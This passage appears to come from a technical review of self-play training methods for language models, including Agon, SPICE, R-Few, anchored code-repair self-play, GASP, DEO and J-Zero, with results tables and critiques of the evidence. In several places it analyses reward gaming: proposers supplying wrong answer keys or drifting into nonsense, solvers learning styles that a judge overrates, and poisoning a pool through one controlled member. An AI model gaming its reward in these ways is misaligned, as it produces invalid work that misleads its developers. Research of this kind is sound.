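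A model from the academic pool that trained on mathematics scored 0.974 on the programming test HumanEval, but the main results for that pool give 0.816. These scores seem incompatible if the test conditions were the same, which is a reason for caution about the other figures.

### Rivals that read each other's work

In *Agon*, Beliaev (2026) trained two rival models using known correct answers. One drafts eight solutions to a problem. The other reads a summary of each draft, with the final answer removed, and writes its own solution. It earns 2 points for a correct answer and a third point if the draft was wrong, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The drafter earns the same rewards except the third point, and the two swap roles at every update. The game is not zero-sum, although Beliaev describes it as competition, because the drafter loses nothing when its rival does better.

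The two rivals are adapters, small sets of weights added to one frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B. Beliaev tested them on 300 hard math problems. Every trained method generated the same number of solutions per training problem.

| Method | Passes per test problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23% |
| GRPO | 1 | 30% |
| GRPO, model revises its own draft | 2 | 35% |
| Two untrained copies revise each other's drafts | 2 | 34% |
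| Rivals without the bonus | 2 | 46% |
| Agon | 2 | 61% |

Agon uses two passes at test time, so the fair comparison is with other two-pass methods, where its gain over GRPO is 26 points rather than 31. An Agon drafter working alone in a single pass also reached 46 per cent. Agon's advantage over single-pass GRPO shrank as models grew, from 24 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 12 points at 4 billion.

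These gains are large, but each comes from one training run, and Beliaev used the test problems to pick the better order of the two rivals. Beliaev also acknowledges that the bonus may help simply by giving more weight to cases with a bad draft, even without rivalry, and that nobody measured whether the two adapters, which started almost identical, developed different blind spots.

### Which failures does a population address?

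Agon, Co-RL and the Stackelberg pools all take their problems from existing collections and have no proposer, so they give no direct evidence on task drift. For several failures, we have to judge population methods by results from games or by inference.

| Failure | Does a population help? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Yes, in principle | Measured in games, inferred for language models |
| Narrow exploits | Yes, for those that exploiters find | Measured in StarCraft, inferred for language models |
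| Shared errors | Only if the members err differently | Measured for language models |
| Degenerate tasks | Not by itself | Inferred |
| A weak judge | Not by itself | Measured for a panel of judges, inferred for pools of debaters |

Training against past opponents would be a precaution against cycling, since no experiment has yet shown a language model's strategies clearly cycling. Past opponents would be easy to add to text games, where stored checkpoints can play and the payoffs are accurate. Preventing repeated tasks requires a memory of past tasks, which a set of past models does not provide.

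The case for exploiters is stronger, because KataGo's weakness persisted through years of ordinary self-play. In a language model league, the exploiter could be a proposer trained against a frozen solver. This would need a reliable validity check, because otherwise the proposer would earn reward most easily by supplying wrong answer keys.

In both Co-RL and Chen and colleagues' audit of Dr. Zero, shared errors depended less on the number of models than on what the models had learned from. In the audit, a second scorer helped little unless it had trained on different documents. Models in a pool also become more alike as they train on each other's answers. In Co-RL, pairs from the same family soon agreed on most problems.

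Using several solvers does not protect against degenerate tasks, because an ambiguous question can make them disagree too. Several proposers might drift in different directions, which would make the tasks more varied without making them more valid.

More judges help little if one argument can persuade them all, as Zhou found with a panel of three. More debaters could make matters worse, since each exploiter also searches for whatever sways the judge. In Hahn and colleagues' pools, the contestants are also the judges, so a shared preference for long answers, for example, would raise both the scores and the reputations of models that write at length. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controlled one member could manipulate duels, inflate that member's reputation and feed harmful examples to the others.

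### What a population costs

AlphaStar's twelve agents each trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, or about 400,000 chip-hours in all. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three-quarters of the hardware went to training opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt at the same design with one main agent and four exploiters, on a system that generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

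Estimating the payoff table also takes compute. In the oracle method, the table has K^n entries for n players with K policies each. Twenty checkpoints of a single model form 190 pairs, and estimating each win rate to within a standard error of 2.5 points takes 400 games, or 76,000 in total. That is feasible for short text games but takes a lot of compute for debates in which every turn runs to hundreds of words.

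Language model populations have stayed small for the same reason. Co-RL has to train two full models. Agon's second adapter adds only about 2 per cent to the memory, but two adapters on one base start with the same misconceptions, and Yang and colleagues measured better results with partners from different model families. The population that takes the fewest resources to train is therefore likely to have the members least able to correct each other.

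## What else keeps a self-play run from collapsing?

The Python gate, the frozen guide in the Lean experiment and the word limits on critics change what constrains the self-play loop instead of adding models. Other methods give the loop documents or human-written examples, stop training the proposer against the current solver, or train the judge along with the proposer and solver. Most of them outscore plain self-play, but few of the runs were long enough to show whether they prevent collapse or only delay it.

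### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the source documents. The corpus has 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general, with no ready-made questions. The proposer reads a document and writes a question, taking the answer from the text, and the solver has to answer without the document. The answers therefore come from outside the model, and the proposer can ask about things the solver does not already know.

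If p is the share of the solver's eight answers that match the key, then

proposer's reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

This formula gives 1 when half the answers match and about 0.04 when all or none do. When two of eight match, it gives 0.82, whereas R-Zero's formula gives 0.50.

The proposer's questions became harder during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, it generated a question at step 50 about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Its question at step 480 was how far away a star would have to be for a moon in a slightly different orbit to produce perfect eclipses.

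After 640 iterations of SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.9 on eleven benchmarks, up from 35.8. R-Zero reached 39.5 at its best, and training with a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer and the same documents reached 43.0. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them, so about three-fifths of the gain over the base model did not depend on the corpus.

Liu and colleagues also tested saved versions of each role against a fixed partner from step 200. The fixed solver's pass rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent on questions from later proposers, while the pass rate on the fixed proposer's questions rose from 55 to 85 per cent with later solvers. The rise shows that the solver improved. The drop could be due to harder questions, but also to more wrong answer keys, because SPICE accepts any question in the right format without checking that the answer follows from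 the document. Dr. Zero's proposer also worked from source documents, and about a quarter of its answer keys were wrong by the third round.

The comparison of reward formulas in *SPICE* is hard to trust. It lists identical scores on all eleven benchmarks for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward and for Absolute Zero itself, even though Absolute Zero uses no documents.

### A few human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added human-labelled questions to R-Zero's loop. Their method, R-Few, uses 1 or 5 per cent (about 2,300 or 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 questions with answers. The proposer's prompt includes up to five of these human-labelled questions as examples. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, but only those of middling difficulty.

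The table shows averages over nine benchmarks. The SPICE scores come from Liu and colleagues' own runs.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All the human questions, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The examples also seem to have kept the proposer's questions more stable. Under R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later rose only because the questions had become much longer and so contained more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions kept roughly the same length and variety throughout.

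The cause of the higher scores is less clear. Yu and colleagues removed proposer training, the proposer's warm-up and the difficulty filter in turn, and each removal lowered the larger model's scores. But they did not remove the human questions or train a solver on those few thousand questions alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning on them might account for part of the gain.

### Valid bugs that people would not write

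In code repair, the tasks can drift away from realistic bugs even though a program can check both the task and the answer. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one model both to insert bugs into working programs, as the proposer, and to repair them, as the solver. A bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one unit test. The solver earns a reward if the repaired program passes every test. The proposer earns a reward of 1 for a valid bug that the solver repairs in one, two or three of four attempts. None of these rules tests whether a programmer would make such a mistake.

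To test repair on realistic bugs, Choi and colleagues collected four faulty versions of each of 127 programs. The table gives the percentage that each model repaired, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Bugs written by people | Faulty model code edited by people | Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
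| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

These scores come from checkpoints chosen on separate validation problems, where plain self-play had improved the repair of human-written bugs. Later in the run, performance on realistic bugs fell, most of all on those that people had written or edited. In another comparison, plain self-play scored only 31.7 per cent on human-written bugs, which would fit a checkpoint from after the decline. Using separate weights for the two roles did not help, and scored 28.5 per cent.

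Anchored self-play adds 900 reference bugs, a quarter from each source, and uses them in two ways. It sometimes replaces a generated bug with a reference bug in the solver's training. It also gives the proposer a small bonus for edits that resemble the reference edits, as measured by a code-embedding model:

proposer's reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

Subtracting the recent average means that the proposer gains only by writing more realistic bugs than it has been writing lately.

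Mixing in reference bugs and adding the similarity bonus worked much better together than separately. The reference bugs alone raised the average repair rate from 29.1 to 29.5 per cent, and the bonus alone raised it to 30.9, but the combination raised it to 36.1. A solver trained with a frozen proposer and the same reference bugs reached only 27.9 per cent, so access to realistic bugs alone does not explain the gain.

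Most of the improvement from anchoring at the chosen checkpoints was on errors made by models. On human-written bugs, anchoring added 1.3 points, fewer than two programs out of 127, but more importantly, it kept performance from falling as training continued. Even 50 reference bugs helped, but the choice of references matters. With human-written references alone, the model repaired 67.5 per cent of human-written bugs but only about 11 per cent of errors made by models.

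### Hard problems as targets

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, used real problems to set a direction for the proposer. From 601 programming problems, they kept 146 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had never solved in 100 attempts, either before or after several training runs. A round then has three steps:

1. The proposer reads one of these problems and writes an easier relative, the "lemma". The training program accepts it if the solver's pass rate is between 30 and 70 per cent.
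2. The proposer sees only the lemma and writes a harder version, the "lift", with a pass rate between 10 and 50 per cent.
3. The solver trains on both.

SGS also showed its proposer an unsolved target, but GASP adds the lift, a step back up in difficulty. The lift does not always lead towards the target. In one example, the target was to find how far a man in iron armour could walk on a grid where nearby magnets stop him. The lemma was to find the largest connected open area in a maze. The lift added diagonal connections, which made the lemma harder but added nothing like the magnets. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer often borrows surface details from a problem or just adds constraints.

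On 216 newer problems, GASP's pass@20 was 33.7 per cent, compared with 31.2 for Absolute Zero and 33.1 for reinforcement learning on the real problems. The gap to Absolute Zero is probably somewhat inflated, because Jana and colleagues chose the GASP checkpoints by their scores on the same 216 problems, while the Absolute Zero model was a single public checkpoint that its developers had chosen using a broader set of tests.

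GASP also solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once across three runs, although a target solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next. The baselines solved none, partly because the selection had removed every problem they could solve. Although the runs lasted only about 50 iterations, some collapsed into similar problems when Jana and colleagues turned off a filter for near-duplicates, so a target does not by itself prevent repetition.

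### Separating the proposer from the solver

All four methods still train the proposer on the current solver's results, so a change in one role can disrupt the other's training. *DARC* (2026) removes this dependence by training the proposer first, on fixed difficulty levels, and then the solver. The proposer's prompt contains a source document, a target difficulty level with a written definition, and the required answer type. The question must make sense without the document, have a single answer consistent with the document, and combine as many passages as the difficulty level requires.

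Fixed difficulty levels give the proposer a stable target, so what it learns to write does not change if the solver begins to give the same wrong answers consistently. However, the levels do not adjust as the solver improves, so a question can match its level's definition and still be too easy. A question can also be hard for reasons that the definition does not cover.

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, dropped proposer training altogether. Their method, DEO, starts from a mathematical fact about the training it replaces. Suppose a proposer maximises its reward minus β times its divergence from the base model. The best possible proposer then writes each task x with probability

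new probability of x = base probability of x × e^(reward of x ÷ β) ÷ constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's tasks earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0.2, and β is 0.4. The better tasks then become e² (about 7.4) times more likely relative to the others, and their share rises from 10 to about 45 per cent. Since the ideal proposer only reweights tasks that the base model could already write, Deng and colleagues select tasks in a way that approximates this reweighting.

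In each round, a frozen model writes 2,000 tasks and then suggests up to five successive revisions of each. The current solver answers the revised task several times, and the revision replaces the old task with probability

min(1, e^((new reward − old reward) ÷ β))

A revised task always replaces the old one if it raises the reward, and sometimes does even if it lowers the reward. The procedure is approximate because it doesn't correct for how likely the model is to suggest each revision, and because it stops after a few steps.

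DEO took 52 to 61 per cent less time than R-Zero. The table gives averages on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

| Method | OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.4 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Frozen proposer, no revisions | 27.5 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| R-Zero | 25.9 | 45.9 | 52.9 |
| DEO | 28.3 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

DEO's leads are small. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by almost half a point. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and revised the tasks for the 4-billion-parameter solver, the average rose by another two points, but nearly all of that gain corresponds to four more correct answers on the 2024 AIME.

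A frozen proposer cannot drift from round to round, but it can run out of useful tasks, as in the Lean experiment. DEO's revisions may delay this, since they raised the share of tasks in the desired difficulty range from 51 to 69 per cent. But DEO keeps no record of earlier tasks between rounds, and it is limited to tasks that the frozen model can write.

Deng and colleagues' method also keeps two features of R-Zero: it treats the solver's majority answer as correct, and it favors questions on which the solver's answers disagree. They acknowledge that such questions may be ambiguous as well as hard. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the solver's most common answer to each question never changes, so it covers a model giving its existing answers more consistently but not a model correcting them.

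### A judge that learns

For open-ended requests, usually no document or program can supply the right answer, so a judge has to score the replies. Once the solver's replies are too good for a frozen judge to tell apart, the judge's scores provide little further training signal. *J-Zero* therefore trains the judge alongside the proposer and solver, with 5 updates for the proposer, 15 for the solver and 8 for the judge in each round.

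The judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, which is the solver's reward. For a task in the proper format, the proposer earns

proposer's reward = 1 − average score − repetition penalty

with a minimum of zero. This resembles the reward under which Kuba and colleagues' proposer sometimes drifted into nonsense. J-Zero offers some protection by training the solver only on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most. A hopeless task on which every reply scores equally badly never reaches the solver, although the proposer still earns reward for it.

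J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of replies ranked by how the models produced them, because a judge that learned from its own scores would reinforce its own biases. In half of the pairs, the solver's reply ranks above the proposer's reply to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other half, the proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results into a reply that ranks above the solver's direct reply. Training raises the judge's score for the higher-ranked reply relative to the other.

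These rankings are assumptions, and one of them was mostly wrong early in training. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the replies, it preferred the solver's to the proposer's in 87.9 per cent of pairs at first and in about 66 per cent later. It preferred the combined reply in only 21.1 per cent of pairs in the first round, but in roughly 70 to 80 per cent by the later rounds. J-Zero uses equal numbers of each kind of pair, so only slightly more than half of the first round's labels were right by this measure.

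Training the judge still helped. With Qwen3-4B-Base and an 8-billion-parameter judge, the results after training were:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method was still improving after ten. Even so, the frozen-judge version achieved most of the gain over the untrained model. The method helped another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, much less, with gains of 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

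### Could all three roles drift together?

*J-Zero* has no dedicated test for joint drift. The solver could learn a style that the judge overrates, and the rule that ranks the solver above the proposer would then train the judge to favour that style even more. The judge's past scores have already shaped the solver's replies, even though the labels do not use its current scores. The combined replies only partly counter this, because the same solver writes their parts.

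Some of the evidence suggests that drift was not severe. Accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, where the answers are known, rose from 44.3 to 51.2 per cent. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs, in which the better reply has the plainer style, rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. It would have done worse on these pairs if it had increasingly rewarded polished writing.

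But RM-Bench uses a fixed set of replies, while the solver is trained to raise this judge's score, much as KataGo's adversaries were trained to beat KataGo. A more direct test would be to freeze the final judge, train a new solver against it, and have outside graders check whether the replies improve as their scores rise. The scores on open-ended tasks can't establish whether the replies improved, because they come from other language models, which may favor the same kinds of replies as the judge.

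### Outside information and length of training

The table orders the methods roughly by how much task-specific outside information they use. The lengths are not directly comparable because the amount of training in an iteration or round differs between methods.

| Method | Outside information | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| DEO | None in its basic form | 3 rounds |
| J-Zero | An existing reward model as the first judge | 10 rounds, or 150 solver updates |
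| GASP | 146 unsolved problems, chosen from 601 with tests | About 50 iterations |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents without questions | 640 iterations |
| Anchored self-play | 900 tasks with tests and correct programs, plus up to 900 reference bugs | 120 training steps |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers | 100 solver updates |

Like SPICE, DARC has a proposer that needs source documents. The J-Zero paper describes its method as using no data, but the judge starts as a reward model that others had already trained on preference data, so the loop still depends on outside judgments of what makes a good reply.

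Whether added information addresses the fault in the training loop matters more than how much of it there is. Fifty realistic bugs helped where tests already ensured correct grading but could not be used to judge whether a bug was realistic. Fifty example questions would do little to fix R-Zero's answer keys, because the answer to each new question needs its own check.

The evidence of stability over a long run is strongest for SPICE, which was still improving late in training. J-Zero's ten rounds are also informative, because R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same experiment, but those ten rounds contain only 150 solver updates. No run in the table reaches the roughly 1,000 steps at which He and colleagues' most stable label-free runs collapsed. DEO's three rounds are too few to test its stability, since R-Zero's decline often begins only after the third.
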